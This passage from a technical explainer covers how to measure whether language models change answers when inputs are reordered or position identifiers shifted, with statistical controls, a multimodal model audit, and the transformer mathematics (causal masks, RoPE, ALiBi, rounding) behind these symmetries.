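The control is still needed at temperature zero, because the scores of the candidate tokens can vary slightly between runs. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A commercial server may process a request alongside a different number of others each time, which can change the order of its additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and one changed token can change the rest of a long chain of written reasoning. Providers can also update a model without changing its name. Some interfaces don't let the tester set the temperature at all. Paruchuri and colleagues, for example, could not set it for Anthropic's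 and OpenAI's reasoning models.

The difference Δ is only a rough estimate of the order effect, because an item that would flip both by chance and because of the order counts only once. Suppose three of an item's six orders give A 90% of the time, and the other three give B 90% of the time. The order largely determines the answer, and the item almost always flips when the tester runs all six orders. But it also flips in 47% of same-order controls, so Δ is only 53 percentage points. The more a model's answers vary by chance, the more Δ understates the order effect. This may be why Δ shrank when Paruchuri and colleagues raised the temperature of Gemini 3.1 Pro. For reordered options, it fell from 5.2 points at temperature 0 to an average of 1.7 at higher temperatures. Another of their measures, the swing in accuracy between orders with chance variation removed, fell by a much smaller proportion,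 from 13.4 to 10.2 points.

A control that repeats only the original order may also underestimate how much answers vary by chance. The model may have seen a public benchmark in that order during training and answer it more consistently than other orders.

Running each of the six orders twice avoids both problems and takes no more runs than testing six orders once and repeating the original six times. The tester then compares how often two runs disagree when they use the same order with how often they disagree when they use different orders. For the item whose orders favour A or B, these rates are 18% and 56%. If order had no effect, they would be equal apart from sampling error.

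### Intervals, paired tests and many comparisons

A model's answers to one item in different orders are not independent, so 100 items in six orders give less information than 600 different items. Testers usually account for this with a bootstrap over items. They draw as many items as the test contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They include all the answers to each drawn item and recalculate the metric. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

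These intervals are often wide. For flip rates, Paruchuri and colleagues report about ±8 percentage points with 150 items and ±12 to 15 with 50. For planning, the half-width is roughly

1.96 √( p(1 − p) / N )

where p is the expected flip rate. Measuring a flip rate of 13% to within 3 points takes about 480 items. To choose the number of items, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends power analysis, which estimates how likely a test is to detect an effect of a given size.

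Chance makes RStd positive even when position has no effect. With 400 questions in a single order, the correct option in each of the four places 100 times, and an accuracy of 75%, RStd would be about 3.5 points on average from chance alone. A bootstrap interval doesn't help, because RStd can't be negative and the interval will almost never include zero. If every question has run in every rotation, the tester can instead shuffle each question's right and wrong results among the four places, recalculate RStd, and repeat many times. An observed RStd larger than 95% of the shuffled ones is evidence of position bias.

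A tester who runs two models or two prompts on the same items should compare the results item by item. McNemar's test uses only the items where the results differ. Suppose model X flips on 15 items where model Y is stable, and Y flips on 5 where X is stable. If the models were equally order-sensitive, each of these 20 items would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur 4.1% of the time. Hanna and Feng use this test to compare whether answers are correct, but it works equally well for flips and for comparing permuted runs with a same-order control.

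A p-value of 4.1% is less convincing if it is the smallest of several. A study of 18 models and five kinds of reordering has 90 combinations, so at a threshold of 5% it would produce four or five false discoveries on average even if order never mattered. Hanna and Feng apply Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five comparisons, the smallest must be below 1% (5%/5), the next below 1.25% (5%/4) and so on, and the procedure stops at the first one that fails. A p-value of 4.1% would fail as the smallest of five.

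### A full case: 18 models that read text and images

In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Six were commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and twelve were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers took 70 to 200 items from each of 12 datasets and tested five kinds of reordering in more than 400,000 runs. They sampled six orders per item in advance and used the same six for every model.

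| Parts reordered | Parts per item | Basis for comparing answers | Average flip rate | Lowest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 4–10 | Chosen option | 36% | 9% (ChatGPT 5.5) |
| Passages of evidence | 3–6 | Short text answer | 41% | 13% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Ranked documents | 2–6 | Short text answer | 26% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Images | 2–6 | Chosen option | 24% | 10% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
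| Mixed text and images | 3–17 | Verdict of another model | 50% | 24% (ChatGPT 5.5) |

No model was invariant under any of the five. The rows are hard to compare because the number of different orders varied. An item with two documents has only two orders, so the researchers ran each several times, while an item with ten options was run in six different orders. The figures for mixed content also depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments of whether an answer's meaning had changed, since the answers were often whole paragraphs and their wording changed on 81% to 99% of items. The researchers checked these judgments for the two Gemini models on 181 items with short known answers. The flip rate based on the judgments was 5 to 11 points higher than the rate from comparing each answer directly with the correct one, so the 50% is probably somewhat too high.

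Averaged over the five kinds, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 13.4%, and Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B had the highest, 62%. Paruchuri and colleagues describe the 13.4% as a share of trials, but their formula gives a share of items. The difference matters because an item counts toward the rate if even one of its six answers deviates.

#### How much of it was chance

Paruchuri and colleagues ran the same-order control at temperature 0 on only two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They planned 12 combinations of model and dataset and reported 8, two of which they then set aside because of faulty items. For reordered options in the benchmark MMLU-Pro, about 51% to 75% of the flip rate remained after subtracting the control. The other four combinations were as follows:

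| Test | Model | Six orders | Same order six times | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (MedFrameQA) | Pro | 0.10 | 0.03 | 7 |
| Images (MedFrameQA) | Flash | 0.14 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Passages (MedXpertQA) | Pro | 0.20 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Passages (MedXpertQA) | Flash | 0.21 | 0.15 | 6 |

All four differences are in the same direction, but some could be due to chance. A rough calculation gives margins of error of about 5 to 9 points. It assumes that the control covered all 195 usable MedFrameQA items and all 150 MedXpertQA items, and it treats the two flip rates as separate samples. Both of Pro's differences are larger than their margins, and both of Flash's are smaller. A paired analysis would probably narrow the margins.

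In an appendix to the audit, the researchers report overall same-order flip rates of 12.7% for Pro and 18.7% for Flash. These are close to the models' average flip rates across the five kinds of reordering, 13.4% for Pro and 18% for Flash. The researchers don't say which datasets the same-order averages cover, so the comparison may be unfair. Even so, it would be a mistake to read 13.4% as the share of items on which the order changed Pro's answer.

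There is less evidence on chance for the other models. Paruchuri and colleagues ran each order three times on the six commercial models, and the repeated answers disagreed in 6% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 31% (ChatGPT 5.4-mini) of cases. Using the majority answer from each set of three changed flip rates by no more than 4 points, which suggests that occasional slips don't explain most of the flips. For an item with a 90% chance of A regardless of order, majority voting would cut the probability of a flip across six orders from 47% to 16%. But voting doesn't help when a model is split evenly between two answers, so some of the remaining flips could still be chance. The twelve open-weight models had no control at temperature 0.

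The researchers also compared the observed flip rates with those of random answers, which would flip on about 99% of items. All six commercial models were far below that. This shows only that the models weren't guessing at random, as the researchers acknowledge, not whether order affects their answers.

#### Faulty items and null results

Paruchuri and colleagues removed 52 of the 70 items in Mantis-Eval, one of the two image datasets, because those items referred to images by position. They removed only 5 of 200 from MedFrameQA. Each of the 18 items left in Mantis-Eval is worth 5.6 percentage points, and the researchers rely on MedFrameQA for their conclusions about images.

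They found two cases in which order had almost no effect on the Gemini models. When they reordered the worked examples in front of 200 school maths problems, answers flipped on at most 0.5% of items. With programming problems, answers flipped on 32% to 54% of items, perhaps because many different programs can solve the same problem. They also reordered the prompt's descriptions of the software tools available to the model. When each request clearly called for one particular tool, none of 200 items flipped, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. On a harder set of requests, Pro flipped on 52% of items and Flash on 55%. Order seems to matter little when the right answer is obvious, so a null result on easy items may not hold for hard ones.

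#### Do more capable models flip less?

Across the 18 models, capability and flip rate had a rank correlation of about −0.95, where −1 would mean that every more capable model flipped less. This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Paruchuri and colleagues estimated capability from whether the same answers were correct. A model that is right in every order cannot flip, so some of the correlation comes from how capability was measured. Measuring it on separate questions would remove that part. The models are also not 18 independent cases, since many belong to the same families. Nor were they all run under the same conditions, since the commercial models ran on their providers' servers and the open-weight ones on the researchers' own hardware, some in a compressed form.

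Comparing models within a family avoids some of these problems. Across four kinds of reordering, the flip rate of Qwen3.5-VL fell from 57% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. The flip rate of InternVL3.5 fell only from 37% to 32% and then rose slightly in the largest model.

Paruchuri and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 18 models at once:

logit p = α(θ − β − δ − γ)

Here p is the probability that a language model gives its most frequent answer to an item in a particular order, and logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). θ is the language model's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and α is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. δ is an average shift for the first, second or later order in the sampled list, and γ is a shift for one item in one order. The typical size of γ was 0.09 for options and 0.27 for mixed content. For an item with α =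 1 and p near 50%, shifts of these sizes change p by about 2 and 7 percentage points. Since γ has the same value for all 18 models, it measures only the order effects they share. The small values suggest that an order that changes one model's answers often doesn't affect others', so a single order is unlikely to be the worst for every model.

Generalised linear mixed models, a related family of statistical models, can also replace the bootstrap. NIST, the US government's standards institute, applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks in its report AI 800-3. It found that the mixed models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

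Asking a model how confident it is does not replace an order test. Paruchuri and colleagues asked seven models for their confidence on MedXpertQA, and flip rates were 9 to 62 points higher than the models' stated doubt (one minus their confidence). But part of this gap arises because each additional run is another chance for the answer to flip. If a model is rightly 90% confident in its answers and gives a different one in a tenth of its runs, it will flip on 47% of items across six runs. That is 37 points above its stated doubt of 10%, even though the model is not overconfident.

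### What a report should state

Official guidance on reporting is still provisional. In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The guide is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff who run benchmarks. The International Network's July 2026 document builds on it but does not cover how to interpret results.

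Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several passages of the draft that bear on symmetry tests. In them, NIST warns that a statistical analysis may not account for variation caused by prompt format or task conditions, and distinguishes variation between repeated answers to the same item from variation that would come from choosing other items. The draft also suggests publishing results for individual items alongside averages. Its Practice 3.3 concerns "qualified claims", meaning claims stated with their conditions and limits. The Princeton researchers support this practice and want it to include a warning that a single run does not establish reliable capability. Paruchuri and colleagues apply the same principle to order by proposing that developers publish flip rates next to accuracy.

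For a symmetry test, a qualified claim needs the following details:

- the model version, the dates of the test, and the temperature, or the fact that the tester could not set it
- the parts reordered, the number of orders per item and how the tester chose them
- the number of items tested, and the number excluded with the reasons
- the rule for deciding that two answers are the same, and the treatment of unusable answers
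- flip rate, mean accuracy and all-orders accuracy, plus RStd if the test reorders options
- the flip rate for the same number of runs in the same order
- intervals calculated over items, and the number of comparisons made

A claim based on the audit's figures could read: "In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature 0 gave more than one answer to 20% of 150 medical questions across six random orders of the evidence, and to 11% across six runs of the same order. The difference is 9 points, with an approximate 95% interval of 1 to 17." Saying only that the model is "sensitive to order on 20% of medical questions" would attribute all 20 points to order, when only 9 remain after subtracting the control.

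Publishing every answer is also useful, because other researchers can then recalculate the flip rate for fewer orders and compare it with their own.

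## Which symmetries a transformer has by design

Some symmetries follow from the structure of a transformer and hold for any weights. If a model fails a test of one of these, the cause must be rounding error or a software bug. A model has other symmetries only if it learned them in training. Interpreting a failure therefore requires knowing which kind of symmetry was tested.

### Self-attention without position information

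A transformer represents each token as a row of numbers and passes the rows through a stack of layers. Each layer has a self-attention step, which moves information between rows, and a feed-forward step, which processes each row separately. Self-attention computes three lists of numbers from each row, called a query, a key and a value. The attention logit of two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The softmax function turns each token's logits into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values.

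If the rows form a matrix X, then

Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V

Attention(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The three W matrices hold weights, d is the number of entries in a query, and ᵀ exchanges a matrix's rows and columns. Reordering the rows of X amounts to multiplying it by a permutation matrix P. Without position information or a mask, the output rows then change places in the same way:

1. The layer computes each query, key and value from a single row, so Q, K and V become PQ, PK and PV.
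2. The logits become PQ(PK)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ, which are the same numbers with rows and columns reordered.
3. Softmax treats all places in a row alike, so the matrix of shares, A, becomes PAPᵀ.
4. The output becomes PAPᵀPV. Since PᵀP changes nothing, this equals PAV, the original output with its rows reordered by P.

Therefore Attention(PX) = P·Attention(X), which is equivariance with ρ(g) = P. The feed-forward step processes each row separately, so the whole stack is equivariant too. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (Xu, Xiang et al., 2023) proves this for the transformer encoder, which has no causal mask.

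Many papers, including *SeqPE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), call this property invariance. Strictly, a token's output is invariant only when just the other tokens are reordered. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) points out that if such a model predicts the next token from the last one, the order of the earlier tokens makes no difference. The model could not distinguish "Sean is hurting Ethan." from "Ethan is hurting Sean." because both contain the same tokens and end in a full stop.

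BERT adds position information to each row before the first layer. Xu and colleagues permute the rows after this step, so every token keeps its original position information. Shuffling the text itself gives the tokens new positions, so the theorem does not guarantee that BERT gives the same results for shuffled text, even though it has no causal mask.

### What the causal mask changes

Models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which sets a token's attention logits for all later tokens to minus infinity. Softmax turns these into attention weights of zero, so no information flows from later tokens to earlier ones. The proof above then fails, because the mask is tied to positions and does not move with the tokens when they are reordered.

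The number of layers determines whether the model can detect the new order. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains this with three tokens in the orders a, b, c and b, a, c. To add numbers to this example, suppose each token's row is a single number (a = 12, b = 0, c = 6) and each layer averages a token's number with those of all the tokens before it.

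| | Order a, b, c | Order b, a, c |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 12, 0, 6 | 0, 12, 6 |
| After one layer | 12, 6, 6 | 0, 6, 6 |
| After two layers | 12, 9, 8 | 0, 3, 4 |

After one layer, the last number is 6 in both cases, because c's output is an average of the same three numbers. The last number would also be the same in both cases with unequal shares, since without position information c's logits for a and b depend only on what the tokens are. But the first output differs between the cases, because the first token can attend only to itself. The second layer averages these outputs, so the last number becomes 8 in one case and 4 in the other.

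*Position Coupling* (2024) applies the one-layer result to arithmetic. If each character is a token, a one-layer masked model without position information must begin its answers to "12+34=" and "21+43=" with the same digit. The correct answers, 46 and 64, begin with different digits, so the model must get at least one wrong.

Deeper models learn to use the order that the mask reveals. Irie recalls experiments from 2019 in which models with 12 to 42 layers worked well without explicit position information. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that a small network could estimate a token's position from such a model's internal rows. The researchers conjecture that the models in effect count the preceding tokens. If the text begins with a special marker, a model could do this by averaging over all tokens so far. The marker's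 share of the average at the nth token would be 1/n, which determines n.

Removing the position information therefore does not make a deep, causally masked model ignore order, and architectures redesigned to ignore order must also deal with the mask. The mask also treats the options of a multiple-choice question unequally, because the model can use the first option when it processes the last one, but not the reverse. Training could still produce weights that give the same final answer for every order, so the architecture allows an ordinary model's answers to change with the order but does not force them to.

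### Learned positions, ALiBi and RoPE

Most transformers also receive position identifiers, and how a model uses them determines whether a position shift (adding the same constant to every identifier) can affect its output.

With learned absolute positions, training produces one vector for each place, and the model adds it to the token's row. Let xᵢ be the row of the token at position i, eᵢ the vector for that position, and M = W_QW_Kᵀ. Leaving out the division by √d, the logit for positions i and j is

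(xᵢ + eᵢ)M(xⱼ + eⱼ)ᵀ = xᵢMxⱼᵀ + xᵢMeⱼᵀ + eᵢMxⱼᵀ + eᵢMeⱼᵀ

Adding 100 to every identifier replaces e₂ with e₁₀₂, a vector that training adjusted separately. Only the first of the four terms is certain to stay the same. If such a model passes a shift test, it has learned to treat the positions alike. A large enough shift also makes the model unusable, because it has no vectors for positions beyond the training length, as *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) points out.

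Press and colleagues introduced ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which adds nothing to the rows and instead lowers each logit in proportion to distance:

logit(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ − m(i − j)

Here qᵢ is the query at position i and kⱼ is the key at an earlier position j. The slope m is fixed before training and differs between the layer's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. The penalty is 3m for tokens at positions 2 and 5, and also for tokens at positions 102 and 105.

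RoPE (rotary position embedding), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced, rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. In two dimensions, the rotation for position i is

Rᵢ = [cos iθ, −sin iθ; sin iθ, cos iθ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the matrix and θ is the angle per position. With the query q at position i and the key k at position j written as columns, the logit is

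(Rᵢq)ᵀ(Rⱼk) = qᵀRᵢᵀRⱼk = qᵀRⱼ₋ᵢk

The last step holds because Rᵢᵀ rotates a vector back by iθ and Rⱼ rotates it forward by jθ, so together they rotate it by (j − i)θ. Adding a constant s to both positions does not change this angle, because (j + s) − (i + s) = j − i.

For example, let θ be 20° and let the query and key both be (1, 0) before rotation. After rotation, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.

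| Positions of key and query | Angles | Difference | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 40° and 100° | 60° | 0.50 |
| 102 and 105 | 2,040° and 2,100° | 60° | 0.50 |
| 2 and 6 | 40° and 120° | 80° | 0.17 |

The rotated vectors at positions 2 and 5 are (0.766, 0.643) and (−0.174, 0.985). Rotations of 2,040° and 2,100° are equivalent to 240° and 300°, so the vectors at positions 102 and 105 are (−0.5, −0.866) and (0.5, −0.866). The shift changes both vectors, but the dot product is 0.5 for both pairs.

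In practice, queries and keys have many more than two entries. RoPE splits them into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. The attention score is the sum of the pairs' dot products. Each dot product depends on the tokens' positions only through the distance between them, so the score does too.

The result for one logit extends to the whole model. After a position shift, the first layer computes the same logits and therefore the same shares. Neither RoPE nor ALiBi puts position information into the values, so the layer's output is also unchanged. The second layer then receives the same rows, and so on up to the final probabilities. This assumes RoPE's rotation speeds stay fixed, but some software changes them for long inputs.

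| Method | How position enters | Position shift in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | A trained vector added to each token's row | May change the output |
| ALiBi | A penalty on each logit, proportional to distance | Cannot change the output |
| RoPE | A rotation of queries and keys | Cannot change the output |

The guarantee covers only changes to the identifiers. Putting filler in front of a text keeps the distances within the text the same, but the added tokens take a share of the attention. Moving a document within a prompt changes its distance from the question, and reordering or reversing tokens changes the distances between them. Neither method guarantees the same answer in any of these cases.

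#### Rounding

Rounding can also break the RoPE identity. Many models run in BFloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. *When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes attention software that computes the rotation in the more precise Float32 format but rounds the results to BFloat16 before taking the dot product. In the example above, this rounding gives 0.5014 for positions 2 and 5 and 0.5020 for positions 102 and 105, although the exact value is 0.5 in both cases. Wang and colleagues found that shifting positions changed the attention shares in LLaMA-2-7B under BFloat16 but not under Float32.

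The errors are larger if the software also stores the positions in BFloat16. This format cannot represent every whole number above 256, so it rounds 257 to 256 and two neighbouring tokens get the same rotation. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) traces a model's recall errors in long texts to imprecise position calculations, which the developers fixed by computing RoPE in Float32.

A tester with access to the model can repeat a failed position-shift test in Float32. If the difference disappears, it came from rounding. If a large difference remains, the software probably handles positions in a way the identity doesn't cover.

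### Renaming the vocabulary

The integers that stand for tokens are arbitrary. A token's integer only selects a row of the embedding matrix, which supplies the token's initial numbers, and a row of the output matrix, which produces its logit as a candidate for the next token. If developers renumber the vocabulary and reorder both matrices to match, the model works exactly as before. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, states this as

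p_θ(z | c) = p_θ′(π(z) | π(c))

Here π is the renaming, c is the text so far and z is its continuation. The original weights are θ, and θ′ are the same weights with the two matrices reordered. The equation relates two sets of weights, so it does not constrain how a single trained model handles renamed text.

Invariance for a single set of weights would require

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every π

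*Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke". If each character is a token, the two phrases differ only by a renaming, so a model that is invariant to renaming tokens must assign them the same probability. An ordinary trained model would assign the first a much higher probability, because training has given each token an embedding that reflects its use in real text. Without fixed embeddings, the model could infer a token's meaning only from how the input text uses it.

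Huang and colleagues built a model with this symmetry by giving each token a new random embedding for every text, which stays fixed within that text. Renaming tokens can still change the result for a single draw of embeddings, but the average over all draws is invariant. The model has to infer each token's role from patterns of repetition, as in solving a substitution cipher. It did this surprisingly well with a vocabulary of 128 characters. After 511 characters, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely candidates it is choosing among) was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly as the text went on, since most tokens appear rarely or never in a short text. Huang and colleagues consider full invariance far too strong for most practical uses.

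A renaming test of the kind Shibata proposed therefore measures how well an ordinary model can decipher an unfamiliar code from context. An ordinary model that fails the test has not broken any symmetry built into its design.

### Can a masked model restore the original order?

One way to guarantee order invariance would be to sort the parts of every input into a standard order before using them. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, study a simplified version of this task. The model receives a reordered list together with the permutation that produced it, and has to recover the original list. Their theorem has the following conditions:

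- The model is a decoder-only transformer, meaning that it uses a causal mask throughout. It consists only of attention layers, with no feed-forward steps, and can have any number of them.
- Each input row contains the data plus a marker for its place in the sequence.
- The input is the permutation matrix P followed by the reordered list Y_P, or the same two parts in the opposite order, with nothing after them.
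- P is any permutation except the one that changes nothing.

Under these conditions, for any weights and any such P, there is at least one original list Y that the model does not place in any block of its internal rows.

The proof relies on the mask, which stops each row from receiving information from later rows. Suppose the original list is Mars, Jupiter and the reordered one is Jupiter, Mars. The input has four rows, with the permutation in rows 1 and 2, Jupiter in row 3 and Mars in row 4. The restored list needs Mars in the row just before Jupiter, so Mars can be placed no later than row 3. But row 3 cannot receive information from row 4, the only row that contains Mars. The same problem arises with every list, because undoing any reordering moves at least one item towards the front. More layers don't help, since the mask applies in all of them.

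Alur and colleagues also prove that either of two changes makes the task possible with only two layers. The first is to remove the mask. In a small experiment with lists of ten items, the average squared error was about 2.5 with the mask, no better than guessing, and 0.00015 without it. The second is to keep the mask but add a blank token at the start and one scratch token per item after the input. The scratch tokens need no meaningful content, because they only provide rows after the whole list where the model can assemble the items in any order.

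The paper's abstract says that a decoder-only transformer of any depth cannot learn the task, which is a broader claim than the theorem. The obstacle in the proof doesn't arise when a chatbot writes out the restored list, because it reads the whole input before producing any words. Alur and colleagues conjecture that written reasoning helps models partly by providing this kind of extra space. DeepSeek-V3.2 restored scrambled expressions more successfully when it reasoned in writing, which fits the conjecture. But that reasoning also had useful content, so the result doesn't show that the space alone was responsible.

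A model can also be invariant without restoring the original order. The one-layer model in the a, b, c example gave the same final output for both orders without sorting them. The theorem rules out one way to achieve invariance under specific conditions, so it cannot by itself explain why a model changes its answer when a tester reorders the options.

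## Shift tests: changing positions and moving text

People use the name "shift test" for two different tests. A position-shift test adds the same constant to every position identifier and leaves the text alone. A moved-passage test takes one passage out of a long prompt and puts it back somewhere else. The correct answer should stay the same in both tests, but they change different things:

| | Position-shift test | Moved-passage test |
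|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of the passage | Change | Change |
| Distances within the passage | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Distance from the passage to the question | Stays the same | Changes |
| Text in front of the passage | Stays the same | Changes |

The last row matters because the causal mask lets a model use earlier documents when processing later ones, but not the reverse. RoPE and ALiBi guarantee that a model passes the position-shift test, up to rounding errors, but they don't guarantee that it passes the other tests.

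### How to shift the identifiers

Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, ran position-shift tests on 11 models with learned absolute positions. (This is a separate study from the 2021 work on scrambled sentences.) Their procedure has five steps:

1. Number the tokens of the input in order, as the model normally would.
2. Add a constant k to every number. The highest number must still fit in the context window.
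3. Put the opening marker, a special token that starts every input, back in its usual position.
4. Insert a separator, the marker that divides texts from each other in training, between the opening marker and the sentence.
5. Score the model at k = 0 and at larger values of k, with the same markers each time.

With k = 100, a three-word sentence gets these identifiers:

| | Opening marker | Separator | Apples | are | red |
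|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| All tokens shifted | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 |
| Opening marker kept in place | 1 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 |

The opening marker has to stay in place because it always comes first in training, so the model has never learned to use it elsewhere. If it moves with the sentence, the model may fail because of the displaced marker rather than the shifted sentence. Sinha and colleagues found that all their models did much better with the marker back in its usual position. Adding the separator helped further. Developers usually pack several sentences into one training window with separators between them, so a sentence that starts mid-window normally follows a separator.

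If the opening marker stays in place, the distance between it and the sentence grows by k. With RoPE, equal results are guaranteed only if every token moves by the same amount, so a test of a RoPE model has to shift the marker as well. Otherwise, the model may fail even if it is working as designed.

### Results on models with absolute positions

The 2022 results cover models that are now old: RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT. To test grammatical judgement, Sinha and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. Shifting the position identifiers sharply reduced the scores of every model except RoBERTa, and the models that generate text from left to right, GPT-2 and OPT, did worst. The researchers also compared the distances between tokens that attended to each other.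 The shift changed the pattern of distances in every layer of GPT-2, but much less in RoBERTa.

More than 70% of the sentences had their lowest GPT-2 perplexity at a shift of zero. If position made no difference, the lowest value would be about equally likely at any shift. But this figure doesn't measure how much perplexity rose at other shifts, since a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. The drop in grammatical judgement is better evidence of harm, because both sentences of a pair had the same shift and an equal rise in their perplexities would not have changed the judgement.

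The researchers tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six benchmarks for question answering and similar tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), accuracy fell sharply on most benchmarks as the shift grew. With five worked examples (few-shot), the losses were smaller but ranged from 2% to 40%. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones and were often less robust.

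Some shifts seemed to help. OPT-30B, for example, had its best zero-shot score on a paraphrase benchmark at a shift of 300. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to favour certain positions. The result could also be chance, because the benchmark has only 408 items. Each score therefore has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the best of several similar scores will often not be the one at a shift of zero.

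Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned models at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300 and tested each at all four. Models scored lower when tested at a different shift from the one they were trained on. Even when the training and test shifts matched, models trained at a shift of 100 or more did worse than those trained at zero.

These failures prove that the models weren't invariant, but the same models might still read a sentence correctly at position 101 of a full prompt. In training, models rarely if ever see a sentence that starts at position 101 with 99 empty places before it, so the unfamiliar gap may explain part of the drop.

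### SHAPE: random shifts during training

Developers can train a model with absolute positions to ignore shifts. In *SHAPE*, Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) added a random whole number between 0 and 500 to all of a text's position identifiers each time the text appeared in training. The model could then rely only on the distances between words, not on their particular places. After training, the researchers used the normal identifiers. Their models translated English into German and used position vectors computed from sines and cosines instead of learned ones.

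The researchers then shifted the positions by 0, 100, 250 and 500 and compared the model's internal vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was almost always 1 with SHAPE, but not with ordinary training. All of these shifts were within the range used in training, so the result doesn't show whether the similarity would stay as high at a shift of 1,000.

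Kiyono and colleagues ran a moved-passage test as well. They joined ten sentences into one input, moved the first to the end and scored its translation. This is an equivariance test, because the translation should move to the end too. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation:

| Training | Sentence in first place | Sentence in last place | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
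| Ordinary | 28.81 | 20.74 | 8.07 |
| SHAPE | 28.51 | 27.06 | 1.45 |

They took these sentences from the training data so that unfamiliar sentences wouldn't affect the results. Some of the drop with ordinary training may therefore be because the model had memorised sentences in their original positions. On new text, SHAPE did about as well as ordinary training (30.49 against 30.46) and ran at the same speed. When the training data contained no long sentences, SHAPE scored slightly higher on the full test set (29.80 against 29.22). These were small translation models, so the study doesn't show that SHAPE would work as well in a large language model.

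### Rounding errors in models with RoPE

Sinha and colleagues argued that their test does not apply to relative position encodings, because a shift doesn't change the distances between tokens and so gives the model nothing new to process. This is true in exact arithmetic, and it also holds for RoPE. But computers round numbers, so the test is still useful for checking whether an implementation is actually invariant to shifts.

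The example in the previous section, with a key at position 2, a query at position 5 and an angle of 20° per position, can show where the error comes from:

1. The software rotates the key by 40° and the query by 100°. It does this in Float32, which is precise enough.
2. It rounds every entry to BFloat16. Between 0.5 and 1, this format can only represent multiples of 1/256, so 0.64279 becomes 165/256, or 0.64453.
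3. After a shift of 100, the rotated vectors have different entries, which round by different amounts.
4. The dot products of the rounded vectors therefore differ, although the exact ones are equal.

| Positions | Exact vectors | Rounded vectors | Dot product after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | (0.76604, 0.64279) and (−0.17365, 0.98481) | (0.76563, 0.64453) and (−0.17383, 0.98438) | 0.5014 |
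| 102 and 105 | (−0.5, −0.86603) and (0.5, −0.86603) | (−0.5, −0.86719) and (0.5, −0.86719) | 0.5020 |

The difference of 0.0006 grows with the length of the query and key vectors. If both are eight times as long, it is 64 times as large, about 0.04. After softmax, this changes the key's weight relative to the others by about 4% (leaving out the division by √d).

*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives a limit on RoPE's base from the same lack of precision. The base determines how slowly the slowest pair of entries rotates. According to the paper, the model can no longer distinguish neighbouring positions unless the base is below 1 divided by the format's relative precision. For BFloat16, whose relative precision is about 0.0078, the limit would be 128. Working models typically use a base of 10,000, so a model doesn't have to meet this limit to be usable. The faster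 pairs can still distinguish neighbouring positions when the slowest ones no longer do.

#### Measuring the change in attention

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of rounding in LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. They ran the same text with two different shifts, Δ₁ and Δ₂, and compared the attention weights:

D = Σₕ Σⱼ (1/(L − j + 1)) Σᵢ |aᵢⱼ(Δ₁) − aᵢⱼ(Δ₂)|

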